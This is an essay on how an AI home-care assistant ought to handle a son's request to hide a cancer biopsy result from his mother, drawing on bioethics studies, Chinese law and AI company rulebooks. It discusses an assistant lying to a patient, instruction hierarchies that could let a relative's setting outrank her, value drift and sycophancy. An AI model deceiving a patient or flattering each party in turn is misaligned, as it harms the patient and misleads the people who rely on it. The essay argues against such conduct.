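One of the three was a 50-year-old woman with acute leukaemia. Her husband told her that she had "some problems" and would recover fully after some infusions. Her doctor recommended a bone marrow transplant during the first course of treatment, but she refused because it sounded excessive for the illness she thought she had. The doctor repeated the advice with each new course, and she kept refusing. After the fifth course she became suspicious, investigated and found out what she had. She then agreed to the transplant, more than a year after her diagnosis.

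Fan could say that the husband had failed by Confucian standards, which require relatives to act in the patient's interests, or that hers was one of the special cases in which a patient really needs to know. The second reply seems right, but it makes such cases very common, because anyone who has to decide about treatment needs to know what it is for. The family could avoid telling her by deciding for her, but Fan considers it an open question whether relatives may refuse treatment for a competent patient without consulting her.

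She had also asked her doctor to speak to her directly instead of always looking for her husband, and said the doctors and nurses "were just smiling". Li and colleagues call this kind of experience abandonment. Another woman's leg went numb after surgery, and her husband and daughter told her she had been leaning on it for too long and should massage it. When she discovered she had cancer, she shouted at her husband for lying to her. These women were isolated from their families by not being told, whereas Fan's theory is that telling the patient isolates her.

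Patients who don't know what is wrong are also less able to look after themselves. A doctor in the study said that informed patients learn from one another, for example when one refuses the unappetising pressure-cooked hospital meals and gets an infection. They can also look up how to care for themselves at home.

### Telling in stages, and finding out anyway

Many relatives don't plan to keep the diagnosis secret forever. The relatives Hu and colleagues interviewed typically began by hiding their own distress and choosing softer words, calling cancer "a lump" and chemotherapy medicine to help the body recover. They revealed more when treatment was going well or the patient grew suspicious. One asked their mother whether she could accept it if her life might not be long. She joked that otherwise the earth would be unlivable, and her calm encouraged her child to tell her the diagnosis step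 by step.

This approach is the best version of family control because it treats the patient's reactions as evidence. It also counters the claim that relatives must choose between brutal frankness and silence. A patient in Li and colleagues' study wanted to learn about her illness "slowly, very slowly", and from her family, because she thought a doctor giving a terminal diagnosis was like a judge announcing a death sentence. A caregiver could have followed that preference.

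A plan to keep a diagnosis from the patient depends on events that the relatives don't control. When one mother's cancer came back, her family needed a new explanation for her new treatment. A man in another family lived for ten months after his diagnosis, and his relatives never dared tell him what the doctor had said. They disagreed about whether to stop treatment and bring him home, and he had no part in that decision.

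Patients also find out by themselves, and Hu and colleagues report that most did. One mother walked into the consulting room alone and asked what was wrong with her. A father searched for his symptoms online, suspected cancer and became very quiet. *Conspiracy of Silence in Head and Neck Cancer Diagnosis* (Saldivia-Siracusa, Dos Santos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 studies covering 662 patients, mostly from Europe and Asia. About 13 per cent had learned their diagnosis from neither a doctor nor a caregiver. Some had overheard a conversation or read their records, and others had noticed their relatives behaving differently. In one of the studies, 62 per cent had found out for themselves.

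Fan might answer that a patient can know something without wanting anyone to mention it, and that a tactful silence lets everybody carry on. Some patients do feel this way, like the woman with the numb leg, who said it was fine for her to bring up her illness but other people shouldn't. That is a good reason for an assistant not to raise the subject with a patient who avoids it, but it doesn't help Mrs Lin's son, because his mother brought it up herself.

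### What Chinese law requires

China's Civil Code has given patients a legal right to informed consent since 2021. According to Li and Iong, Article 1219 requires doctors to inform the patient, and lets close relatives make medical decisions when she can't express her will. But the law also lets staff inform relatives instead when explaining things to the patient would be inadvisable, and relatives will say it is if they think the news would crush her.

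Practice lags behind the law. Li and Iong write that doctors still frequently ask relatives to sign patients' consent forms. Hu and colleagues cite a survey of 190 medical staff in Nanjing, in which about 71 per cent favoured telling patients directly, yet 72 per cent left the decision to the family. Hu and colleagues suggest that doctors often comply with relatives' requests because relations between doctors and patients are strained.

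China's legislature has made informing the patient the normal rule. Chinese law doesn't govern the care of a woman in Manchester, but it is relevant if her son says that telling her would impose a foreign standard on a Chinese family.

### Four ways of not telling

"Don't tell her" could be a request for any of four acts, and they need separate justifications:

- **Not raising the subject.** The assistant talks about other things and leaves the biopsy alone unless she mentions it.
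- **Referring the question.** When she asks, it says that the doctor has the result and helps her to reach the doctor.
- **Evading.** It changes the subject or answers a different question, and gives her no route to an answer.
- **Lying.** It says that the doctor found nothing serious, or that it doesn't know.

If an AI caregiver doesn't bring up what the relatives want withheld, the patient can still ask about it. If she asks and the caregiver refers her to someone who can answer, she has to wait but knows where to get the answer. Evading her question neither leaves her free to ask nor tells her where to find out, and it keeps the information from her only if she gives up. Lying goes further, because it gives her a reason to stop asking.

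True statements can also be used to deceive. The leukaemia patient did have "some problems", and a tumour may well be a lump. But if relatives choose such words so that she will believe she doesn't have cancer, they are deceiving her. A caregiver that used the same words to begin a fuller explanation would not be deceiving her.

Mrs K. M. was a young mother whose family asked that she not be told she was dying. Once she told the junior doctor that she wanted to know, the doctor could no longer simply avoid raising the subject. Referring her question to the senior doctor would be reasonable, since a junior may not be the right person to explain a terminal illness, as long as the junior actually passed it on. Evading the question would confirm her complaint that nobody was talking to her.

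The patient was weak, chemotherapy was unlikely to help much, and she had two small children to make plans for. Her case seems special even by Fan's standards. She begged the senior doctor to give her hope and said that she needed to see her children grow up, which might sound like asking for a lie. But Hu and colleagues point to psychological therapies that reduce hopelessness in cancer patients, so deceiving her wasn't the only way to protect her hope.

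*Controversies in Oncologist-Patient Communication* allows doctors to override a patient's wishes in rare cases that meet five conditions. The patient must be at risk of significant preventable harm; overriding her must be likely to prevent it; the benefits must outweigh the risks; persuasion must have failed, with no reasonable alternative left; and the doctor must restrict her autonomy as little as possible. Even then, the article favors partial truths and generalities over untruths or avoidance. Mrs Lin's son can't meet the fourth condition, because nobody has tried talking to her. If he knew she had once attempted suicide after bad news, he would have a serious reason for caution, and the assistant should urge him to tell her doctor at once.

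### What changes when the assistant is a machine

The relative who asks that the patient not be told may also control the software. A son who runs the patient's account might read her conversations, change the settings or cancel the subscription. A doctor can listen to him and still decide what to tell her, but an assistant may treat his instruction as a setting. Its developer therefore has to decide in advance which instructions an account holder can give about another competent adult. It would be fairest to explain those limits to him when he sets up the device, before he relies on it.

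Software could also enforce silence much more thoroughly than people do. In Hu and colleagues' study, one woman left the room to "buy something" because her tears would have given the secret away. A doctor in Beijing or Tianjin worried that a new colleague might let the diagnosis slip. Many doctors also dislike keeping the secret. *Delivering serious news in palliative care and its relationship with moral distress* found that withholding information at the family's request was the source of moral conflict palliative care doctors reported most often. Their reluctance gives the patient some protection. An assistant that obeyed the son would have no such reluctance and would give the same false answer at any hour.

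On the other hand, Mrs Lin can question her assistant when nobody else is there, and can ask other chatbots too. Cao and colleagues, who followed 25 patients in China, found that some used chatbots to work out what their diagnostic reports implied. A 27-year-old with thyroid cancer used a chatbot to compare three operations before choosing one, and another patient checked one chatbot against others because she didn't trust a single answer. All but one of the patients were 30 or younger, so Mrs Lin, who is 76, might not do the same. But if she did, she might discover her assistant's lie as soon as she showed another chatbot a photo of the hospital's letter.

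Suppose Mrs Lin's letter is in English, and she holds it up to the assistant's camera and asks what it says. Translating her own letter for her is different from announcing a result. A relative at the Uganda Cancer Institute, quoted in *Exploration of clinical ethics consultation in Uganda*, spoke to the doctor in English because the patient couldn't follow it. If the assistant refused to translate the letter, or translated "carcinoma" as "inflammation", it would likewise be using Mrs Lin's limited English to keep the result from her. It can warn her that the letter contains a serious result and ask whether she wants to hear it now or with someone beside her. If she wants to hear it now, the assistant should translate the letter accurately.

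The assistant may still be a poor choice to break the news. A biopsy report may not show how far the cancer has spread or what treatment is possible, and she is likely to ask about both next. The assistant also can't sit with her afterwards. In one of the studies that Saldivia-Siracusa and colleagues reviewed, 89 per cent of patients wanted to hear their diagnosis from a doctor and 9 per cent from a relative.

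Chatbots also make mistakes with medical records. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told Dying Mum She Had 'Years' Left* (2026) reports a woman's claim that ChatGPT misread her mother's cancer records, gave false reassurance and discouraged urgent family conversations before her mother died. OpenAI's promotional story *When answers ran out, she asked ChatGPT* (2026) describes a woman who gave the chatbot months of symptoms and blood results, and says its suggestion of an antibody test led to scans and a biopsy that found thyroid cancer. Neither story shows how often chatbots are right, but a mistake about cancer is serious enough that the assistant should involve a doctor quickly. The risk of a mistake is not a reason to keep the result from the patient.

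### The son's instruction

The assistant has some reason to simply obey Mrs Lin's son. He has known her all his life, and he may have seen how she reacted to her husband's death or a friend's illness. He will also be with her after her conversation with the assistant ends. If the assistant refuses outright, he may switch it off, and she would lose her medication reminders as well as a source of honest answers.

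The case for refusing the relative's request outright is that he has no right to decide what a competent woman learns about her own body, and that she can't plan until she knows. But refusing outright ignores what he may know about her, and it might frighten him into hiding the hospital's letters as well.

The assistant could accept part of the request. It might tell him, "I won't bring up the biopsy before she sees the doctor on Thursday, but I won't tell her anything false. If she asks me, I'll tell her there is a result and help her get it. Would you like to talk to her first, or be there when the doctor does?" He then knows what the assistant will do, and has a good reason to speak to her himself. The assistant can also ask what he is afraid of. Hu and colleagues mention similar strategies for doctors, such as acknowledging the family's request and looking for common goals, but say the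 evidence for them is still weak.

Agreeing not to raise the subject is reasonable only while someone else is going to tell her. If the son cancels Thursday's appointment or attends it alone, staying silent would help keep her from finding out at all, so the assistant should make sure the clinic knows she hasn't been told. The assistant also can't stay silent if she needs to act on the result, for example by stopping a medicine before surgery.

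### Mrs Lin's question

Then she asks what the doctor found. The son wants the assistant to say "nothing serious". This would spare her a bad night, and Fan holds that lying to someone for their good can be admirable. But she might cancel Thursday's appointment because she thinks she is well, or turn down treatment as the leukaemia patient did. If she later discovers the lie, she will have less reason to believe the assistant when it warns her that a rash is dangerous. Answering "I don't know" would be just as false if the assistant has the result.

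Changing the subject avoids a false statement and lets the patient drop the matter if she was asking half-heartedly. But the assistant can give her the same chance without being evasive by asking whether she would like to hear about it now. If it starts talking about dinner instead, she may reasonably suspect the worst and have nobody to discuss it with.

Telling her immediately that she has cancer arguably best respects her question, since she is competent and the result is hers. But she may want only the main points, or want her son there. If the assistant knows the result but not the treatment plan, its answer would also be incomplete.

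A referral seems the best first response, provided it is honest and leads to a conversation with the doctor. The assistant could say, "The result is back, and your doctor has it. She can explain what it means and what happens next, so it would be better to hear it from her. Shall I ring the clinic now? And would you like anyone with you?" Mrs Lin will probably guess that the news isn't good. A developer can make the referral less revealing by having the assistant refer questions about all biopsy results to the doctor first, including the harmless ones.

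The assistant must also decide whether to tell her that her son asked it not to discuss the result. Telling her would show her who has been making decisions about her and let her object, but it could also start a quarrel on the night when she most needs him. The assistant can reasonably leave this out at first, because she asked about the biopsy. But if she asks whether her son told it to keep quiet, it should say that he did, and that he seemed worried about her.

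She may not accept the referral. Suppose it is Friday evening, the clinic is closed until Monday, and she says, "I want to know now. Is it cancer?" The assistant can check once that she is sure and offer to call her son or an out-of-hours nurse. If she still wants the answer, the assistant should give it, because waiting until Monday would mean withholding it against her express wish. It should tell her that the biopsy found cancer, that the report doesn't say how far it has spread, and that it will help her reach the doctor on Monday morning.

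Fan would probably object that even asking the patient how much she wants to know puts a burden on her that her family should carry. It does put some burden on her, but she took on part of it when she asked her own question, and the assistant can't spare her the rest without deciding, on her son's word, that she didn't mean it.

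## Which commitments should hold in every culture

If the assistant answers Mrs Lin truthfully, it goes against her son's request, and he could fairly ask why its designers' commitments should outweigh his family's customs. Five commitments may be worth keeping with every patient: giving accurate medical facts, not lying to them, protecting them from abuse and serious harm, leaving the final decision to them if they are competent, and showing equal regard. All five leave room for local practice, and much of the disagreement is about how much room.

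### Accurate medical facts

Professionals disagree about whether a chatbot's medical answers should be the same in every language. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues surveyed 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States for *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026). There were 170 respondents from medicine, 121 from natural language processing (the field that produces language models) and 57 from anthropology. They chose between two positions. The first was that answers should rest only on current science, whatever the language of the question. The second was that language is part of a cultural identity with its own ideas of illness and healing, so the answer should refer to that culture's medical practices.

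At least 75 per cent of the anthropologists in each country chose the second position, adaptation. Among medical professionals, 57 per cent chose it in the United States, 47 per cent in Spain and 35 per cent in Germany. Each country's sample included at most 20 anthropologists, so their percentages are rough. Among the six groups from medicine and computing, only the German medical professionals differed clearly from an even split.

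The choice didn't separate the content of an answer from its delivery, so neither position fits well for someone who thinks every patient should get the same facts in a way that suits them. This view was the most common in the 44 relevant comments, appearing in 13. In another eight, people pointed out that language isn't the same as culture.

That second complaint matters a lot for Mrs Lin, who speaks Mandarin and lives in Manchester. If the assistant based its answer on her language alone, it might tell her how hospitals in China arrange a scan, which wouldn't help her. Bui and colleagues make the same point about Spanish, since a question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires.

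Where the patient lives is a much better reason to change the answer. The American guideline decides who needs osteoporosis treatment by combining bone density with a risk tool that uses about ten variables, while the tool in German-speaking countries uses more than fifty. Recommendations on bowel cancer screening also differ between countries, and in a study that Bui and colleagues cite, ChatGPT couldn't reliably give the right recommendation for a given country. Guidelines differ because the committees that write them work with different health systems and weigh the evidence differently, not because the body works differently in each country.

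A test that ignores location can penalise good advice. *Beyond the Rubric* gives examples from the Indian sexual-health chatbot that scored badly on HealthBench. The chatbot, Myna Bolo, belongs to a women's health charity in Mumbai:

| The user's question | Myna Bolo's answer | What the marking criteria required |
|---|---|---|
| Can I breastfeed in public? | No law against it; a shawl gives privacy | American legal protections, and how laws vary between countries |
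| Which fish can I eat while pregnant? | Low-mercury fish sold in India, such as rohu and pomfret, cooked thoroughly | Fish from an American list |
| What does a contraceptive coil cost? | Free in government hospitals; private fees vary | American insurance cover and prices in dollars |
| My period is two weeks late. Is this normal? | Common causes, and a pregnancy test "if there's a chance" | An explicit recommendation to take a test if sexually active |
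| I gave birth two weeks ago and cry every day. What medicines can I take? | Herbal tea, warm milk, meditation, and see a doctor | Examples of antidepressants, such as sertraline |

The chatbot seems plainly right on the first three questions. Mercury is dangerous to a baby in either country, and only the fish on sale differ. In the answer about the late period, the adaptation is mostly in the phrasing. "If there's a chance" avoids implying that an unmarried woman has had sex where that is taboo, and it works as long as she knows how she could have become pregnant.

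The answer about depression is harder to defend. *Beyond the Rubric* argues that antidepressants need a prescription in India and that the designers built the chatbot to refer people to doctors. But sertraline needs a prescription in the United States too, so this isn't a cultural difference. The woman had asked about medicines, and the chatbot could have told her that effective ones exist and that a doctor would have to prescribe them. Its answer might instead have led her to conclude that warm milk was the treatment.

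(Two of the paper's own authors reviewed the answers, and the charity checked their themes. Outside clinicians might have sided with HealthBench more often.)

An AI caregiver may adapt its answers to local laws, prices, guidelines and food, but it should describe what a drug or disease does the same way in every culture. Traditional medicine is a good test of this. Bui and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 80 per cent of people in Africa rely on herbal medicine for primary care, and a benchmark on which models repeatedly defaulted to Western treatments. An assistant that never mentions herbs won't be much help to those patients. An AI caregiver can tell a patient which herb a herbalist would recommend, what trials of it have found, and whether it is safe to take with her tablets. It shouldn't tell her that the herb shrinks tumours just because people around her believe it does.

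Poverty is another reason to adapt advice, because it changes what a patient can get. Samprón, Balak and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical universality in medicine*, describe a young man with a broken spine whose hospital has no implants to stabilise it. The surgeons do the part of the operation they can, then complete it some weeks later, when his family and neighbours have raised the money for the implants. If a caregiver had mentioned only the treatment he could afford, his family would not have known what to raise money for.

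Nobody has yet tested whether patients do better with consistent answers or adapted ones, according to Bui and colleagues. Developers can't settle the question by polling language models. When the researchers told 11 models to answer the survey as medical professionals, the models chose consistency 84 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for real medical professionals.

### Not lying to the patient

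A caregiver that never lies can still choose whether to raise a subject, when, in whose company and how gently. Segal and Hodges (2012), in *Care Across Cultures*, describe a case that requires all of these choices. In traditional Navajo belief, spoken words can shape reality, so talking about death can bring it about. A patient who believes this would think that a doctor who told her "You could die of this" had put her in danger.

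The caregiver could ask a patient early on, while she is well, how she likes to talk about illness. It could then truthfully explain what her tablets do to keep people strong, instead of describing what happens to people who stop taking them. Avoiding talk of harm becomes harder if she has to choose between two treatments and one of them can kill. The caregiver might then describe the risk to "some people with this illness" without mentioning her. If that is still too much for her, she can name someone to hear the information on her behalf.

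Segal and Hodges also describe an 85-year-old Russian man in an American hospital whose scan shows that cancer has spread to his spine. His daughter stops the doctor from telling him and says, "Doctors in Russia would never do such an unkind thing!" The man says only that "we want to do what is best". Segal and Hodges think the doctor rushed and should have found out how the family worked before saying anything. They accept that it may be right to tell the man gradually, indirectly, or not at all. A doctor could do any of these without telling him anything false. The daughter would give up only the guarantee that he stays ignorant even if he asks.

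Some lies do good, as Fan's example of the Gestapo shows, so it is reasonable to ask why a caregiver shouldn't judge each case on its merits. (The lie to the Gestapo deceives an enemy to protect a friend, whereas a lie to Mrs Lin would deceive the person the assistant is there to help.) Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. But *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the company's statement of how the models should behave, lists conditions in which rules work better, including when errors would be severe, when judgement may be unreliable, and when a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model.

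All of these conditions seem to apply to Mrs Lin's assistant. A mistake could make her miss a treatment. The assistant would have to judge her son's reasons mainly from his own account, and relatives would soon learn which reasons persuaded it.

Kind lies also make good news less believable. Suppose 10 scans in 100 find something serious, and the caregiver tells half of those 10 patients that their scan was clear. Then 95 patients hear "clear", and it is false for five of them, or one in 19. The other 90 have clear scans, but if they know the caregiver sometimes lies about results, they can't fully believe the good news.

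The hardest case for this commitment may be a woman with dementia who asks every morning where her husband is, though he died ten years ago. If the caregiver tells her, she grieves as if for the first time, and by lunch she has forgotten. It could instead say, "You're thinking about him. What was he like?", which is true and may be enough. If it isn't enough, the argument for saying "He's at work" is much stronger than the argument for lying to Mrs Lin, because this woman can't use the truth to decide anything. That argument is equally strong whatever her culture.

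### Protection from abuse and serious harm

Suppose a care robot is helping Mrs Lin to dress and sees long red marks on her back. They could come from a beating or from *gua sha*, a traditional Chinese treatment in which someone scrapes the skin with a smooth edge. A robot that had never heard of gua sha might report her son for abuse when he had only treated her sore shoulders, but knowing only that many Chinese people use it might lead the robot to mistake an assault for treatment. While her son is out, the robot should ask her how she got the marks.

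Culture can change what marks on a woman's body mean and what help she would accept. One woman would ring the police, while another would ring her sister or her imam first. But culture shouldn't change whether the caregiver treats violence against her as a problem. A husband's claim that wives in his culture expect to be hit is no reason to protect his wife less, and he isn't a reliable witness to what she expects.

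If a home assistant sends alerts to the relative who set it up, those alerts may go to the person hurting the patient. The patient needs a way to reach someone the relative didn't choose. She should also know beforehand what the assistant will report and to whom, since legal reporting duties differ from place to place.

"Serious harm" is a vaguer category than abuse, because people are entitled to take risks with their own health. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion may die. If she is competent and knows this, the caregiver should not trick her into accepting one. It can check that she understands the risk and that the refusal is her own and not her elders'. So the commitment covers harm that other people do to her and harm she doesn't know about, but not harm she knowingly accepts.

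A child can't accept harm in this way. The adolescent Warao boy with tuberculosis and his family refused hospital, and the nurses in Maceió respected that until he was in intensive care. With a commitment to protect him, the nurses would have known that the family's refusal had a limit, though not on which day to stop waiting. Under the same commitment, the caregiver should call for help when a family listens politely but changes nothing and someone is still in danger, a situation that Leininger's repatterning leaves open.

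### The competent patient's final say

Samprón and colleagues describe a 25-year-old woman who recently immigrated and is losing her sight to a brain tumour. A male relative who speaks the surgeon's language insists that the surgeon talk only to him and refuses surgery on her behalf. The surgeon uses the available translation tools to offer her the information directly. Once she understands it, she chooses to let her relative handle the communication.

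He gets much of what he wanted, but he now speaks for her because she asked him to, and she can change her mind. Samprón and colleagues don't say what happened with the operation. She delegated communication to him, but that alone doesn't give him the right to refuse surgery that could save her sight. The surgeon should ask her about that separately.

In every culture, a patient should have the final say over her own care, and nobody else may take over her decisions without her agreement. Practice can still vary a great deal. She can have her whole family in the room, hear the news last, or follow her brother's advice every time. Because her final say covers only her own care, she can refuse a drug but can't compel a doctor to prescribe one or make the assistant insult her aide.

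Segal and Hodges write that culture shapes what autonomy means, and that in some cultures respecting it can mean putting loyalty to family ahead of individual choice. Yet they advise finding out whether the Russian patient is comfortable with how his family handles information. If he decides not to take charge, they count this as his own "culturally informed autonomy", so he still chooses who makes the decisions.

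Giving the patient the final say also has a practical advantage. A woman who has it can give it to her son if she wants family-led care, but if custom gives it to him from the start, she can't get it back unless he agrees. Letting the patient decide therefore suits both Mrs Kim in Los Angeles, who thought her children should decide about life support, and a woman who wants to run everything herself, whereas the custom suits only Mrs Kim.

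Fan would say, rightly, that this isn't neutral, because it treats the individual as holding the authority and the family as borrowing it. Families who agree with Fan have to put up with a question they find unnecessary and perhaps cold. That seems better than leaving the other woman with no say at all, but it is still a burden, and it falls mostly on people who don't write the rules.

### Equal regard

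Equal regard means giving the same weight to each person's interests, whatever their culture, sex, caste or income. It doesn't require treating everyone identically. If a married couple share an assistant and custom puts the husband first, the assistant can greet him and read him his messages first. But if they both fall, it should first get help for whoever is more badly hurt.

Language models can fail at this without anyone instructing them to. Bui and colleagues cite a study by Xu and Hu, who gave GPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen3 mental health tasks in Chinese and in English. With Chinese prompts, the models made more stigmatising judgements and rated depression as less severe. A Mandarin speaker might therefore get less urgent advice than her English-speaking neighbour for the same symptoms, without either of them knowing. Excusing this as adaptation would be a mistake, because if people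 in some culture are slower to admit that they are miserable, a caregiver should take the same words from them more seriously.

Samprón and colleagues derive the rest of medical ethics from this commitment. They argue that all patients have the same moral worth and are therefore entitled to the same basic protections, and that a doctor's obligations can't vary with the patient's culture. Their scheme places universal principles above revisable rules, and those rules above everyday practice, where cultural variation mainly belongs.

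The second step needs more support, because someone could accept that all patients are equals and still conclude that a doctor should respect each family's own way of deciding. The argument works better against a particular kind of unequal treatment. Suppose Mrs Lin and her English neighbour both ask about a biopsy, and the assistant gives the neighbour a true answer and Mrs Lin a false one because she is Chinese. Mrs Lin then has less protection than her neighbour, even though she didn't ask for less.

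### What UNESCO, doctors and AI companies have committed to

Several public bodies have set roughly this limit. In 2005, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the *Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights*. According to Samprón and colleagues' summary of Article 12, nobody may use cultural diversity to justify infringing human dignity, human rights or fundamental ethical principles. They also cite Article 6.3 for the claim that collective authority can't replace individual autonomy, although that clause is mainly about research on communities. UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity* contains much the same limit on appeals to culture, even though its purpose is to defend diversity.

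Neither text would directly help Mrs Lin much. UN News' *UNESCO adopts Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights* (2005) reports that delegates adopted the bioethics declaration by acclamation, and that states would still write laws suited to their own cultures. The principles are also very general. *The interplay of ethics and genetic technologies in balancing the social valuation* cites the scholar Andorno's view that this generality was justified because nations define autonomy, justice and solidarity differently. But if a country can define autonomy for itself, its doctors can endorse the declaration and keep telling the family first.

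The World Medical Association, which represents over ten million doctors, adopted a revised code of ethics in 2022. Annoni (2025), in *Toward a Global Bioethics*, reports that the code requires doctors everywhere to respect each patient's autonomy and informed consent, and that it passed by unanimous vote after four years of consultation.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) explains how the company adapts ChatGPT for different countries. A local version may change an answer's wording or tone, but it must include the same facts and give them the same weight. A strict reading would rule out the Indian list of fish, so OpenAI presumably means that the same question about the same place should get the same facts.

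OpenAI makes an exception for local law. If a government requires ChatGPT to leave something out, OpenAI promises to tell the user in each response what type of information is missing and why. Mrs Lin's assistant should treat her son's request in much the same way. It may hold something back for a while, but it shouldn't pretend otherwise.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for its models, prohibits severe harms, such as violence and mass surveillance, wherever the models run. Its commitments on localisation and on access to safety-critical information apply to OpenAI's own consumer products. OpenAI encourages other developers to follow them but doesn't require it, so a home-care company could build Mrs Lin's assistant on an OpenAI model without making either commitment to her.

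The rulebook also ranks instructions by their source. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and a later instruction overrides an earlier one of the same rank. If the software treats both Mrs Lin and her son as users, her later question should override his request for silence. If the care company lets him type the request into a settings page and passes it to the model as the developer's instruction, his request outranks her question unless a higher rule forbids it. The result could depend on a choice that an engineer made without thinking about families.

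Anthropic's constitution has a similar gap. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect a user's right to decide "things within their own life and purview", and to care about her wellbeing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* also mentions high standards of honesty. These principles favour Mrs Lin. But Askell and colleagues also want Claude to respect the reasonable product decisions of operators, the businesses that build on the model, and her son is not quite an operator or the user.

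Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow its document.

### Are these Western values?

One objection is that lists like these present Western values as universal. The best-known textbook of medical ethics, by the Americans Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, sets out four principles: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. Annoni quotes the philosopher Søren Holm, who argued that a theory like this, developed from American morality, will mirror American society and may not transfer to other societies. Other critics call the approach Western, white and male-centred, and point to its emphasis on individual consent.

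AI companies are open to the same criticism. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's first constitution, from 2023, drew on sources that included the UN's human rights declaration and Apple's terms of service. Apple's terms are not the product of a worldwide moral consensus.

The objection also applies to some extent in bedside care. *Navigating Complexity*, a study of palliative care staff in Sweden, found that they slipped into talking about "us" and "them", especially when discussing whether to tell patients the truth. They associated "us" with words such as "secular" and "science". A commitment to honesty can lead caregivers to look down on families who see the matter differently, which makes it harder to hear what those families fear.

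Still, where a principle came from doesn't settle whether it is right. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin defended universal principles in *Against Relativism* (1999). In a passage that Annoni quotes, she describes people who reject relativism even if nobody has yet agreed on a universal set of norms. On this view, a critic who shows that the American list is parochial has given a reason to write a better list, but hasn't shown that relativism is true.

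The history of American medicine also makes "Western" an odd label for telling patients the truth. The American Medical Association's code of 1847 called on doctors to withhold news that might harm the patient. In the 1961 survey that Blackhall and colleagues cite, nine in ten doctors still took roughly the position of Mrs Lin's son, and by 1979 almost all of those surveyed favoured telling the patient. (Segal and Hodges date the later survey to 1997, but the article they cite for it appeared in 1979.)

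A relativist could reply that American culture simply changed, and Segal and Hodges do cite the patients' rights movement and developments in the law as part of the reason. Samprón and colleagues would call the change progress, because they think medical ethics improves by finding and correcting errors. Their account explains at least part of what happened. Doctors who kept quiet to protect patients believed the news would do harm, and the evidence from China and elsewhere mostly doesn't support that belief. People can recognize this factual mistake whatever they think of individualism.

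But the same history is a reason for modesty, because doctors in 1961 agreed with one another almost as completely as doctors in 1979 did. Askell and colleagues expect that parts of their document will one day look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong". A firm commitment can hold for every patient now and still be open to revision for every patient later, but it rules out an exception for Mrs Lin alone because her son has mentioned culture.

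People who raise this objection also tend to assume that non-Western people share a single view. *Autonomy in Japan* responds to Sullivan, a critic who describes one East Asian bioethicist, Akabayashi, as committed to a global discussion through universal principles and another, Fan, as a defender of local traditions. The paper calls it a misunderstanding to label one a universalist and the other a relativist, but nobody in the exchange suggests that the two agree. In the interviews in Tianjin and Beijing, most people wanted to know their own diagnosis. An assistant that set out to follow "Chinese values" would have to choose which Chinese people's views to follow.

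Some philosophers would rather not seek one shared ethics. *Religion Welcome Here* defends a "pluriversal" approach, which engages with many moral and religious outlooks on their own terms but sets five constraints: civility, change from within, justice, non-domination and tolerance. *On Religious Influence in Bioethics* replies that bioethics needs some degree of universality, at least for problems that cross borders. The two positions may be close in Mrs Lin's case. A son who controls what a competent woman learns about her own body looks like a case of domination, and "change from within" is a reason for the assistant to try to persuade him before overruling him.

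Annoni identifies a trade-off that affects every such list. "Do no harm" is so general that nearly everyone accepts it, but it can't settle much, since Mrs Lin's son and her doctor would both appeal to it. A list detailed enough to guide a doctor will contain things that some cultures can reasonably reject. Accurate facts and protection from violence seem fairly safe from this objection. The competent patient's final say is the most open to it of the five, because it assumes that decisions belong to the person rather than the family. The best defence is probably that the patient can choose to let someone else decide.

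Annoni also points out that only doctors' representatives could vote to adopt the World Medical Association's code, although it affects nurses and patients too. Annoni compares this to the richest countries writing rules for the whole world after inviting comments from everyone else. The AI companies' documents come from a far smaller group than ten million doctors. Emmer De Albuquerque Green and colleagues want minimum standards for AI in care, with independent oversight. They also want people who give and receive care to have a structured role in setting those standards, because an open invitation to comment will favour whoever has the most resources.

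A developer could test its list of commitments before any regulator requires it to. It could show the list to Chinese families in Manchester and ask the parents and the adult children separately what the assistant should do when a mother asks about her biopsy. If most parents wanted a true answer and most children wanted to protect them from it, the claim that honesty is a foreign imposition would look rather weak. If most parents wanted their children to decide, the developer would have good reason to offer that option much earlier and make it easier to choose.

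## How to tell adaptation from value drift

A developer that has settled on its commitments still has to check whether its assistant keeps them. This is hard because the assistant will give different patients different answers both when it is adapting well and when it is drifting from those commitments.

### What changes in each

An assistant's response depends on its commitments and on what it knows about the patient:

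response = f(commitments, knowledge)

Adaptation changes only what the assistant knows about the patient, while value drift changes its commitments. Suppose Mrs Lin tells the assistant that her son should handle her test results. An assistant that adapts stops reading them to her, as it would for any patient who asked. Now suppose she has said nothing new, but the assistant's values have drifted, so it gives less weight to her say over her own results and more to keeping her son happy. It also stops reading them to her, and she would notice no difference in its behaviour.

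This check can be more direct for software than for a nurse, because a developer can keep a copy of January's assistant and give it March's facts. If the old copy also stops reading out the results, the new facts explain the change. If it keeps reading them out, something in the system has changed.

The assistant may also have lost knowledge it once had. *Drift No More?* (2025) separates "context drift", in which a model loses or garbles information during a conversation, from "alignment drift", in which it departs from its intended policies or values. If an assistant forgets that Mrs Lin asked to hear everything, it may leave things out even though its values haven't changed, and it then needs a better memory rather than retraining of its values.

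In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) use "value drift" for any shift in the values a model expresses during training. They measure it by asking the model questions, such as whether to stop immigration, and tracking how often its answers are supportive, opposed or neutral. That works for a model in training, which has no patient to adapt to. The values an AI caregiver expresses in its daily work can shift for good reasons, so a developer has to compare its responses with the facts about the patient held constant before calling a shift drift.

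### What drift can be confused with

Sycophancy, or agreeing with people to please them, can look like value drift. An assistant might tell Mrs Lin's son that silence is the kindest course, then tell his mother an hour later that she has every right to know. It may have been trying to please each of them, without any change in its values. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) links sycophancy to assistants that change their stance without acknowledging it. A developer can test for sycophancy by keeping the facts the same and changing only what the speaker seems to want to hear.

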